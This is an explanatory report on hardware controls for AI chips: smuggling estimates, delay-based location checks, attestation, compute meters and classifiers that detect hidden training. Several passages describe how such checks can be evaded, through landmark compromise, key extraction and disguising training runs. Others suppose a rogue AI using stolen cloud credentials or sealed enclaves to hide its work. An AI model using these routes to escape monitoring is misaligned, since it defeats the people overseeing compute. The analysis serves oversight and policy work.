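# Hardware controls on AI chips after sale, and whether they could cut off a rogue AI's compute

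## What does it mean to regain control of a chip after it has been sold?

Hardware controls on AI chips, known in the literature as hardware-enabled mechanisms, are features of a chip, its built-in software or its casing that report on or limit how the chip is used after its maker has sold it. They are meant for processors built to train and run AI models, especially the data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units) made by the American company Nvidia. Governments restrict who may buy these chips but have trouble enforcing the restrictions, so they are interested in hardware controls. Some AI safety researchers also see the controls as a possible way to cut off the computing power of a rogue AI, meaning an AI system that pursues its own ends outside the control of its developer or operator.

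Both uses start from the same weakness in export controls. An export licence, a government's permission to ship a product abroad, governs a sale. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it can look into the buyer, the destination and the declared use before a shipment leaves. US rules also forbid the buyer from sending the chip on to China afterwards, but nothing in the chip enforces that rule, so a GPU smuggled from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen works as well as before.

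Enforcement then falls to investigators, who have little money. According to the Center for a New American Security's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), the likely profits from just three reported smuggling cases were more than double the bureau's annual budget for enforcing export controls. US officials also can't count on foreign police. Singapore prosecutes fraud under its own laws but, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*, does not enforce unilateral US export controls.

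The seller knows little more than the government about where its chips go. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which build them into servers with other firms' parts and sell the servers to data centres or cloud providers, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*. He said the chips that ended up in China came from "our customers' customers' customer".

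The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, shows how little control Nvidia has had over its chips after sale. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 of them (Grunewald 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). Nvidia later said that visits to more warehouses had accounted for "substantially" all the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. Nvidia checked by sending people to count boxes, with the customer's permission. Its only sanction was to refuse further orders, which left the chips already delivered working. It had put Megaspeed on a no-sale list in June 2025, after inspectors got the impression that the company did not want them to open some of the boxes.

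### How many chips have gone astray

Nvidia denied for years that its most advanced chips were leaking into China. At the December hearing, Huang said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first public acknowledgement of the smuggling. Diversion is the movement of a lawfully sold chip to a place or user that the export rules forbid. Huang had the most reason to deny it, so his admission settles that it happens, but not how many chips are diverted.

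Estimates of AI chip smuggling have risen. In 2023, CNAS expected smugglers linked to China to obtain thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year if they tried. In 2025, its analysts estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000.

The most careful current estimate of how many AI chips have been smuggled into China comes from *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI computing. Because chips differ in power, Epoch AI counts them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a widely used data-centre GPU) that could do the same amount of arithmetic per second. Its median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

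Epoch AI estimated the figure in two ways. The first added up diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations, reduced the total because some allegations may prove false, and scaled it up for undetected smuggling, giving about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of grey-market sellers in China by the volume each one moves, giving about 700,000. The agreement between these estimates is only limited support for the figure. The first depends on a guess at the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI puts between 10% and 80%, drawing on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The second takes much of its method and some of its inputs from CNAS. Two cases, Megaspeed and the server maker Supermicro, also account for about 252,000 of the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents allegedly diverted, and no court has decided either case. Epoch AI allows for the possibility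 that Megaspeed diverted nothing.

Customs records provide a check that doesn't depend on journalists' sources. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, interprets this gap as a sign of chip smuggling. Two countries' trade figures can differ for innocent reasons, but a sixfold difference in this one product is hard to attribute to bookkeeping.

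In November 2026, the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis gave a higher estimate of over 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware having reached China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts this to at least 1.5 million chips by assuming that the figure covers only the chips' rated power. SemiAnalysis has not published how it converts chips into power, and if its figure includes the rest of the server or the cooling, the number of chips is lower.

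Before the hearing, Nvidia called diversion "a drop in the bucket". A spokesperson quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* put it at less than half of one per cent "in recent court cases". That figure counts only what has reached court, and it measures diversion from the seller's side. Epoch AI's median estimate also looks modest from that side, at about 3% of the world's AI computing power, but the same chips make up a third of China's, and export controls exist to limit the buyer's share. I would not rely on any single number here, but "several hundred thousand" diverted chips is a fair reading of the evidence.

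### Computing work, keys and signatures

AI chips are used for training and inference. Training produces a model by processing large amounts of data and adjusting the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference means using a finished model, for instance to answer a question or carry out a task. Engineers measure both in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers.

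An H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, told developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. At full speed, one H100 would need about 3,200 years for a run of that size. Ten thousand would need about four months, and longer in practice because chips seldom run near their peak. Inference takes far less hardware, and one server with eight H100s can run a copy of many large models. Inspectors looking for big clusters will therefore find a training run much more easily than a single running copy.

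Firmware is the low-level software, stored on a device, that starts the hardware and governs its basic functions. Most of the proposed controls are implemented at least partly in firmware, so they depend heavily on who can change it. Chip makers protect firmware with digital signatures. A signer holds a private key, a long secret number, and publishes a matching public key. Software combines the private key with a message to produce a signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message and that the message has not been altered. Working out the private key from the public key is impossible in practice.

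An AI chip signs statements about itself with its own private key, which gives a remote party reason to believe them. The maker signs the chip's firmware with the maker's private key, and the chip won't load firmware that fails the signature check.

This arrangement depends on a root of trust, the part of the chip whose key everything else relies on and which nothing else verifies. When the power comes on, the root of trust checks the firmware's signature, the firmware checks the next layer of software, and so on upwards. Someone who extracted the chip's private key could sign messages as the chip, so a laptop in Beijing could pose as a GPU in Malaysia. Every control described below is only as strong as the chip's tamper resistance, which is how difficult it is to extract the key or alter the device in other ways.

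### Knowing, proving and stopping

"Regaining control" of a chip can mean knowing where it is, proving what it does, or stopping it. Discussions of chip controls often conflate these powers, even though they differ considerably.

Location verification shows where a chip is, or at least where it cannot be. It does not affect the chip itself, so enforcement depends on how people act on the result. In 2025, CNAS suggested that BIS require owners outside the United States to prove periodically that their chips are not in China, as a condition of importing more. An owner who could not prove this would lose future supplies, but the missing chips would keep running.

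Remote attestation uses a signed statement from a chip to prove the chip's identity and what software it has loaded. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) extends this idea under the name "verification". A user makes a claim, say about the amount of computing in a training run or the dataset behind it, and a sealed-off area of the processor backs up the claim without exposing the data. Both methods depend on the user's cooperation, because the chip keeps computing even if the user sends nothing. A distant party can at most withhold something the user needs, such as the key to an encrypted model, until it receives a satisfactory statement. The user can still run other models on the chip in the meantime.

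A usage licence is a signed, temporary permission that a chip needs to keep working at full power. CNAS calls it an "operating license" and compares it to the product keys that unlock commercial software, except that the maker or a regulator must renew it periodically. If the owner turns out to have obtained the chip in breach of export rules, or refuses a legally required check, the licensor withholds the renewal and the chip can no longer work at full power.

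A governance module is a secure processor attached to an AI chip that monitors the chip's work and enforces rules. It is meant both to provide proof of what the chip is doing and to stop it. The best-known design is flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee. A usage licence leaves the decision to a remote party, whereas a governance module could apply a rule locally, for example by blocking a training run above a set size.

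Of the four proposals, only the usage licence and the governance module could cut anyone off. They still rely on the other two to identify which chips to refuse. Without that information, a licensor could only cut off everyone or no one.

Chinese companies can use AI chips that never enter China. Megaspeed, for example, rented servers in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Grunewald explains that this is generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. He estimates that smuggled and remotely rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. A location check on the rented chips would find nothing wrong, so officials would need evidence about the customer or the work being run.

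### Where the idea came from

The modern proposals began as a way to monitor training runs rather than to stop smuggling. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist then at Harvard, published *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, named after a language model from Google's DeepMind. The paper proposed a way for states to check one another's compliance with future rules on large-scale training. Firmware on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory. Developers would keep records detailed enough to show an inspector which training run had produced those weights, and governments would track chip sales so that nobody could build up a hidden stock. The scheme was meant to detect violations and left the response to governments.

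*Secure, Governable Chips* followed in January 2024 and changed the priorities, with CNAS naming export enforcement as the promising near-term use and leaving international agreements on AI for later. Its proposed design centres on a hardened security module that stops the chip from working unless its firmware, software and any required licence are valid and up to date. CNAS noted that much of this already existed in commercial products. For example, iPhones block unauthorised applications, and Google remotely checks that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. CNAS also conceded that makers had not generally designed such features to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware.

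The proposal also gave companies a commercial reason to take part, which Shavit's scheme had lacked. If chips could enforce limits themselves, the US government could replace sweeping bans with narrower rules about particular users and uses, and American firms could sell more. CNAS wanted the Commerce Department to promise chip makers access to export markets in return for building the features in. This incentive helps to explain why the idea was pursued through export controls.

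As smuggling estimates rose, policy settled on the mildest of the three powers, locating chips. CNAS's 2025 recommendations for chip designers include software-based location verification but not licences. The Chip Security Act, now before Congress, and the tracking software that Nvidia has begun to require of customers are also meant to detect diversion.

AI safety researchers have also considered the stronger mechanisms, first as a way to enforce limits on training by developers and states, and later as a possible defence against a rogue AI. A smuggler has to buy, move and hide chips, but a rogue AI might not. For example, it could steal a cloud customer's password and use chips that are still where their lawful owner installed them, with valid licences.

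## How can a chip's location be checked from a distance?

Export officials can already check a chip's location through on-site inspection. An inspector reads the serial numbers on a sample of chips and compares them with the exporter's records. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) rate this method as highly effective but slow, costly and intrusive, and would reserve it for high-risk exports.

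Smugglers can fool an on-site inspection. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with Supermicro shipped servers to China and replaced them with non-working replicas bearing manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during the inspection.

Avellar and Grunewald describe cheaper ways to check. Auditors could watch by live video and ask staff to do something unscripted, such as holding up a code, because software can now fake a video feed in real time. Officials could also pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to the nearest US embassy. All of this takes staff, and officials would have to keep doing it for hundreds of thousands of chips, so most proposals rely on the chip's own electronics for routine checks.

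Satellite positioning is an unreliable way to check a chip's location, because the person being checked could fake the signals. The civilian GPS signal is unencrypted, so anyone with a transmitter can imitate it, and one research team built a working imitator for about $200. Reception is also a problem. GPS is accurate to about three metres in good conditions, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. But satellite signals are weak, and data centres are full of metal and radio interference.

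Internet addresses have a similar weakness. Public registries link each address to an organisation and a rough location, but an owner can route traffic through a relay in another country, making a server in Shenzhen appear to be in Kuala Lumpur. Mobile phone masts and wifi networks would locate a chip more accurately, but the chip would need an antenna, and a determined owner can imitate those signals too.

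IAPS prefers to measure how long a chip takes to reply to a message. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is close by, whatever equipment its owner has. The method probably needs no new hardware, because it can use the private key already in each chip.

### Timing a signed reply

The check needs a trusted server in a known place, called a landmark. The server sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns the signature. The server stops the clock when the signature arrives, then checks it against the chip's public key. If the signature is valid, the holder of the private key received the number and replied within the measured time.

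The random number has to be fresh. Otherwise the owner could have the chip sign a batch of replies in advance and store them on a computer near the server. The reply has to be signed because an ordinary "ping", the short message that network engineers use to measure delay, doesn't protect the measurement from tampering. According to *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (2019), attackers who can both lengthen and shorten such delays can make a machine appear within a few tens of kilometres of a place they choose.

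The round-trip time sets an upper limit on the distance between the server and the chip:

distance ≤ speed × (round-trip time ÷ 2)

The time is halved because the signal travels out and back. Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre and 300 km in a vacuum.

If a server in Singapore gets a valid reply from a chip after 8 milliseconds, the signal had at most 4 milliseconds to travel each way. The chip is therefore within 800 km if the signal went by fibre, and within 1,200 km even if it travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there or on the Chinese mainland. Any valid reply within about 13 milliseconds would rule out both Hainan and the mainland.

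The result is much less informative about where the chip is. The area within 1,200 km of Singapore includes Malaysia, much of Indonesia and southern Vietnam. A chip licensed for Malaysia could have moved to southern Vietnam or those parts of Indonesia and still passed.

Assuming that signals travel at their speed in fibre gives a smaller circle, but an owner with a radio or laser link could exceed that speed, since signals cross air at almost vacuum speed. Nobody can exceed vacuum speed, but a test that uses it often fails chips that are where their owners say they are, because internet traffic takes roundabout routes and waits at junctions. After some experiments with real delay data, IAPS thought that such failures might occur more than half the time.

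IAPS imagined a chip in Tokyo and a landmark in Osaka, with a one-way delay of 4.665 milliseconds between them. At fibre speed, the chip must be within 933 km of Osaka, which rules out China. If the buyer resold the chip to a company in Shanghai, the delay would be 24.24 milliseconds and the limit 4,848 km, so officials could no longer rule out China and would have grounds to investigate. But if the limit is calculated at the speed of light in a vacuum, it is about 1,400 km even for the chip in Tokyo. That reaches the Chinese coast, so officials couldn't rule out China for that chip either.

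The remedy is to put servers closer to the chips. IAPS expects a few servers to be enough for each of North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, which are far from restricted countries. East Asia would need roughly one per major city. Seoul, for example, is about 600 km from the Chinese port of Qingdao, so a server in Seoul would need a chip's reply within 4 milliseconds to rule out that the chip is in Qingdao. This limit assumes that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum.

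Each millisecond the chip spends signing adds 150 km to the distance limit, assuming the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum. A practical system therefore needs a chip that signs quickly as well as a nearby server.

### How an owner might cheat

An owner can easily delay a reply by holding it back or sending it on a detour, but this only enlarges the circle in which the chip could be, so a chip in Malaysia would look as though it might be in China. A smuggler would need a faster reply, but light takes about 17 milliseconds to go from Singapore to Shenzhen and back, even in a vacuum, so a chip in Shenzhen can never meet the 13-millisecond limit. Officials therefore have to treat a slow reply as a failure to rule out China, whatever the owner's explanation.

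This protection is weaker if officials want to know where the chip is, not just that it is outside China. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how software could estimate a chip's most likely position from its delays to several landmark servers. An owner can distort that estimate by delaying replies to some servers more than others. IAPS cites a 2010 experiment in which added delays moved a machine's apparent position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection.

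Sources disagree about whether an owner can also speed up a reply. Dorsey (2026) writes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a Heritage Foundation commentary, that attackers can add delay but cannot reduce it. IAPS points out that they can lease "dark fibre", spare cable that carries no public traffic, to send replies much faster than over the ordinary internet. Public routes can be very slow. The average round trip from Seoul to Shanghai takes about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than the one to Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away.

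The disagreement matters less than it seems, because it depends on how officials convert delay into distance. If the owner leased a cable, software that assumes typical internet delays would underestimate the chip's distance. The formula above would not, because it already assumes that the signal travels in a straight line at full speed. To beat the fibre version of the formula, the owner would need radio or laser links for much of the route, and no signal is fast enough to beat the vacuum version.

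The landmarks are a more serious weak point. They are ordinary servers, and an attacker who took one over could make it report any response time. IAPS cites research in which control of a third of the landmarks shifted the calculated position by about 700 km. The simple test could fail even more easily, since one compromised server in Singapore could clear a chip in Shenzhen by reporting a delay of 8 milliseconds. Officials could reduce the risk by keeping landmarks out of China, requiring more than one server to agree, and keeping a registry of where each chip should be, so that a sudden change in its usual delay stands out.

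The check also depends on the private key staying in the chip. An accomplice's computer in Singapore can't help by relaying messages, because it would have to send the random number to the chip in Shenzhen and wait for the signature. With a stolen copy of the key, it could sign the number itself and reply in a millisecond.

James Petrie, a computer security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, said in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that, according to Nvidia's public documents, the key is on the silicon, where it is very small and hard to remove. Extracting it would take highly specialised tools, but a state might have them. To address this risk, Tee and Happel propose in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that a GPU be identified by the physical quirks of its hardware instead of a key. Their prototype recognised GPUs it had seen before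 with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small-scale tests.

### What researchers have demonstrated

Several sources report that delay checks have worked on the H100, but they give few details. Avellar and Grunewald describe a successful prototype as "rudimentary". According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, a demonstration on H100s used servers from Google Cloud Run, a commercial service, as landmarks. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that campaigns for the Chip Security Act, mentions "working prototypes" in *The Chip Security Act* and claims that the method in general is precise to about 50 miles (80 km). Dorsey claims only that the method can identify the country a chip is in.

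None of these accounts identifies who built the H100 prototypes or gives a measured error. They are reasonable evidence that an H100 can sign a random number while a server times the reply. They provide little evidence of how precisely the prototypes located a chip, and none of how well the prototypes would work against an owner trying to cheat.

The best measurements of accuracy come from other chips. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, rented GPUs from cloud providers and checked whether the machines were where the providers claimed. They used RIPE Atlas, a public network of measuring devices in known places. For a machine with an Nvidia B200, a newer chip than the H100, 169 devices responded. The researchers discarded one because its reply time was physically impossible for its registered location, which suggests that the registered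 location was wrong. The other 168 placed the machine within 44 km of the advertised data centre and ruled out all 11 decoy sites. The nearest device measured a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds, so by the formula the machine was at most 79 km from that device at fibre speed.

The result was less precise where the measuring devices were sparser. A machine with a V100, an older Nvidia chip, was located to within 270 km of its declared site. In another test, the researchers measured round-trip times between 30 reference points and the host of a rented GPU, which was advertised as being in Sofia. The tightest limit on the host's distance from a reference point was 3,168 km, and the test could not rule out that the host was in Reykjavik.

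These figures show what timing can achieve when nobody is cheating. For the B200, the researchers timed a network connection to the host machine, not a signed reply from the GPU, and the hosts had no known reason to interfere. A regulator would have to add the signing step and expect some owners to interfere. Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia is developing its own check, based on delays in communicating with Nvidia's servers, which would first appear on its newer Blackwell chips. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* describes the check as about as accurate as other internet-based location services.

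A network of landmarks would be cheap by the industry's standards, although the estimates have risen. In 2024, IAPS estimated that several dozen servers would be enough and that setting up the network and running it for several years would cost under $1 million, but it called its per-server figures "extremely tentative". Later estimates assume 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each a year, according to Transformer. Avellar and Grunewald give the same total, $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, plus less than $1 million to develop the firmware. The upper figure is about the price of 500 H100 chips, at roughly $25,000 each. Renting capacity from cloud companies, as the H100 demonstration did, could cut the cost, but regulators would then have to trust those companies' security and what they say about where the servers are.

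### Privacy and closed networks

Many buyers dislike the idea of a chip that reports to an American company. Chinese authorities have questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, and Transformer links their concern to the proposed tracking law. Nvidia replied that its chips contain no "kill switches" or back doors. American trade groups have called the tracking requirements burdensome, and some critics fear that foreign buyers will switch to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei.

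Supporters reply that the check reveals very little. Burga, in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, argues that it identifies only a broad area, tens to hundreds of miles across, and transmits no private data. The check shows which chip replied and how long the reply took, but nothing about the models or data on the chip. The CAIS Action Fund adds that data-centre operators already record the power use and temperature of each GPU, which can reveal more about a customer's work. Under the bill it supports, companies would hold the location data and contact the government only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

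The reply is convincing about the data on the chip but less so about the chip's location. Precision depends on the number of servers and their distance from the chip, so an operator could later make the measurement more precise by adding servers. IAPS itself suggests that a dense network might verify locations to a single data centre, and that officials could use location data to find large clusters that may be training AI models. Foreign customers might also not be reassured that an American company holds the records, since that company would have to report suspicious cases to Washington.

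A different design would answer more of the objection. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that a secure processor attached to the chip could contact the landmarks itself, potentially without identifying itself to them, and calculate its own position. It would then issue a signed statement saying only that the chip is in a permitted area, which is the one fact export officials need. Officials would have to trust the processor to do the calculation correctly, so this design needs better protection against tampering than one that only sends a signed reply.

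Data centre firewalls also pose a practical problem because they usually block unexpected messages from outside. The B200 machine that Alpay and Alpay tested did not respond to ordinary pings, so they timed a connection to a port that its operator had left open. In routine use, the chip's software could open the connection from inside, as IAPS assumes for its basic design, and the server could then send its random number and time the reply. The owner would still have to permit that traffic.

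Some sites, including many that handle secret work, have no outside connection. The CAIS Action Fund points to alternatives in the bill for these sites, such as on-site audits or certification by an American-headquartered company that keeps secure control of the chips. Replica servers could fool an audit, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors switch on a chip and have it sign a message on the spot, which a dummy box with the right sticker could not do.

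### When a chip stops answering

The check also misses the period when much smuggling happens. A chip can reply only when it is in a working server connected to a network, so the check cannot locate it in a crate or a warehouse. Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer that smugglers typically import chips legally into a country such as Malaysia through a shell company, relabel them and ship them on to China. Chips that take this route would never report, so they would never fail a location check.

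Officials would therefore have to act when a chip fails to respond, which can happen for many innocent reasons, such as the chip being broken, switched off, in storage or behind a misconfigured firewall. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. At that rate, an exporter with 100,000 chips abroad would lose contact with about 450 a year through breakdowns alone. Investigators could still pick out a diverted shipment if they had a registry and a deadline for first contact, because its chips would go missing together, while faults are scattered across many sites.

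Burga argues that location checks would be a great improvement on the present, when officials receive no signal at all. An owner can easily take a chip offline, but the missed check alerts investigators, who can then focus on the chips that stop responding. Avellar and Grunewald propose following a missed check with a video inspection and then a visit. That could work well against a company that wants to keep buying chips, but a shell company has usually disappeared by the time an inspector arrives, and the visit would only confirm that the chips are gone.

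Meanwhile the chip keeps working, which the CAIS Action Fund presents as an advantage. The check changes almost nothing for a buyer in Shenzhen who already has the chips and does not mind being caught.

IAPS suggests that a later version could be "region-locked", like printer cartridges that work only in one part of the world. The chip would shut down, or exchange data with other chips more slowly, if it had not verified its location recently enough. In a 2025 talk, *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and sponsor of the Chip Security Act in the House, similarly proposed combining proof of location with licences that expire.

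Either arrangement would make false alarms far more harmful. If chips in their reported locations failed the vacuum-speed test as often as IAPS feared, an automatic lock would shut down the servers of customers who had done nothing wrong. Officials running a reporting scheme could instead add a server or telephone the owner.

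## How can a chip prove what it is and what it is running?

Remote attestation goes further than a location check because the chip's signed statement also shows a distant party, the verifier, what software the chip has loaded. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have offered this since the H100. Nvidia publishes few details of how it works, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the process in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, partly by intercepting messages between an H100 and its driver software.

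### From a key in the silicon to a signed report

At the factory, Nvidia burns a secret key into fuses on each GPU. Nobody can change the key afterwards, and only one security processor inside the chip can read it. Nvidia also issues a certificate, a signed document that ties the matching public key to that chip. A short chain of certificates links it to a root certificate that Nvidia signs for itself. The verifier keeps its own copy of the root certificate, so an attacker can't substitute a fake one.

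When the chip starts, it takes a fingerprint of each piece of firmware before running it. The fingerprint is a hash, a short number calculated from the whole file. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and finding a second file with the same hash is impossible in practice.

The hashes from this "measured boot" show the verifier which version of the firmware the chip loaded. The signature check only stops a chip from loading firmware its maker never signed, and an old version with a known security hole may still carry Nvidia's genuine signature. The H100 also combines its fused secret with the hashes of certain firmware to generate another private key, which it uses to sign its reports. A report signed under one version of that firmware therefore can't pass for a report from another.

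To request a report, the verifier sends a fresh random number, as in the location check, and the chip includes it in the report. The H100's report contains 64 records, each with the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. The verifier checks the signature, checks with an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked any of the certificates, and downloads the approved hashes, which Nvidia's *Architecture Overview* calls "golden" measurements. If any hash differs from the approved values, the verifier concludes that the chip is not in the expected state.

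The GPU's report covers only the GPU, so the rest of the server needs a separate check. *C8s* (2026) describes a design in which the server's main processor hashes the firmware, the operating system and the user programs before the operating system starts, and the GPU's evidence goes into the same report as those hashes. Intel describes a similar arrangement in which its own verification service works alongside Nvidia's, which checks the GPU.

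### A seal against the machine's operator

Nvidia built attestation to support trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a chip that the machine's operator cannot read or alter. It markets the feature as confidential computing, for training on sensitive data, private inference and protecting valuable models from theft. A hospital, for example, could rent GPUs from a cloud company without letting the company's staff see patient records. The attestation report lets the hospital check that it is sending those records to a genuine GPU in sealed mode.

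The seal depends on the server's main processor as well as the GPU. The hospital's software runs in a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the main processor encrypts. Data travels between the virtual machine and the GPU in encrypted form, and the GPU blocks outside access to its protected memory and to most of its controls. Gu and colleagues tested the block on the controls by trying to read every address in an H100's control region from outside. About 8% of the reads returned a value in ordinary mode, compared with 0.02%, or 1,042 fields, in sealed mode. The researchers called on Nvidia to explain what those fields are for.

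*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the first version, on the H100, leaves the GPU's memory and its direct links to other GPUs unencrypted, while the B100, from the later Blackwell generation, encrypts both. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that another Blackwell chip, the B300, can be protected in groups of up to eight GPUs, with different customers using different groups. A customer still can't verify the software that manages the links between those GPUs, or how it routes their traffic.

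Confidential computing is designed to protect the user from the operator, whereas a regulator would suspect the user, the owner or both. The check that Gu and colleagues traced starts inside the user's own virtual machine, and a user can avoid it by running the chip in ordinary mode. The design also isn't meant to stop sophisticated physical attacks, which an owner has more opportunity to try than anyone else. A sealed area would hide a rogue AI's work from the cloud company just as well as it hides a hospital's.

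Nvidia's online verification service collects the user's internet address and the GPU's unique identity. This data could help a regulator build a register of chips, but the register would include only chips whose users had asked for verification.

### Loaded software and the model it runs

Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the contents of a verification result, which include the GPU's model and identifier, its driver and firmware versions, and whether the hashes match. The result also shows whether the chip checked its firmware's signatures at start-up and whether its debugging functions are off. No entry identifies an AI model, describes a job or counts operations, so two GPUs with the same result could be doing different work, one answering a chatbot's users and the other training a new model.

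Attesting the whole server comes closer to proving what the chip is running, because the verifier can check which program the server loaded. But an approved program can still run an unapproved model. Developers usually run models with a general-purpose serving program that reads the weights from a separate file. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the signed measurement covers the software loaded at launch. If the program fetches the weights after launch, the measurement is the same whichever model it runs.

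To close this gap, the approved program would have to hash the weights before using them, add the hash to a signed report and refuse to load any other weights. The verifier could then compare the hash with a list of hashes of approved models. A list of forbidden models would be much weaker, because someone who had stolen one of those models could get past the list by changing a single weight by a tiny amount. This would change the model's hash but barely affect its behaviour. A verifier using the approved list would still reject the altered model.

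### Counting the computing

Even with both hashes, the verifier would not know how much computing the chip had done. Checking a limit on training, such as the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in the revoked US order, requires a meter. The H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses and power use, and adapting them would be the cheapest approach, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). But the counters were designed for debugging and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against an owner who wants to cheat.

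Petrie has proposed scattering about 10,000 small circuits across the chip, each counting down an allowance of computing. They would take up less than 1% of an H100's transistors. A governance module in a tamper-resistant enclosure could do the counting instead, since it would monitor all the instructions and data passing to and from the chip. Ansari cites a review that found no working prototypes of on-chip mechanisms, and an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop them fully.

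No single chip comes near the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, so someone would also have to add up the readings and know which chips had worked on the same job. The total would be little help in identifying a rogue AI running on one server. Eight H100s at full speed for a year perform about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 1/400 of the threshold, and the meters would show the same figure for any customer who used a server that heavily.

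Ansari rated 20 governance mechanisms for readiness in April 2026. "Near-term" means that a mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research, and "requires R&D" means that it is plausible but has no working prototype. These are the ratings for methods of proving what a chip has done:

| What the verifier wants to know | Method | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of a job, such as whether it included a safety test | Attestation from a sealed area | Requires R&D |
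| How much computing a chip did | Meter on the chip | Requires R&D |
| How a developer trained a model | Saved snapshots of the weights, with parts of the training rerun as a check | Requires R&D |
| Whether a chip is training a model | Classifying work from power use and similar readings | Deployable where the operator cooperates, near-term where it does not |

Ansari marked down sealed areas partly because they did not support several GPUs at once. Blackwell chips partly fix this by supporting groups of eight, but a large training run needs far more. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, the 2025 survey, suggests that chips could produce verifiable reports of the computing, data and training techniques behind a model, but calls for more research on tamper resistance, privacy and cost.

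### Telling training from inference

Classifying workloads as training or inference is further along because the two use electricity differently. Both run data forward through the model. Training also includes a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each weight and takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. The weights are then updated.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used a classifier to detect training from nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already report, including power draw, temperature and memory use. They sampled the readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It correctly identified 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged about 3% of other work. At that rate, a single check of 100,000 chips that were doing no training would produce about 3,000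 false alarms.

Over five rounds, the researchers then disguised training as other work, retrained the classifier on the disguises and tried new ones. The classifier averaged 95.2% against a type of disguise it had not seen before. Its detection rate fell to between 43% and 87% for disguises the researchers had designed with full knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier. Training spread over several GPUs was much harder to hide, and the classifier caught at least 99.6% of it.

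These results depend on genuine sensor readings. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that an operator who controls the server's software could return false ones. The method would therefore need a protected path from the chip's sensors to the verifier. Without one, it is better suited to a cloud company monitoring its tenants than to a regulator monitoring the cloud company.

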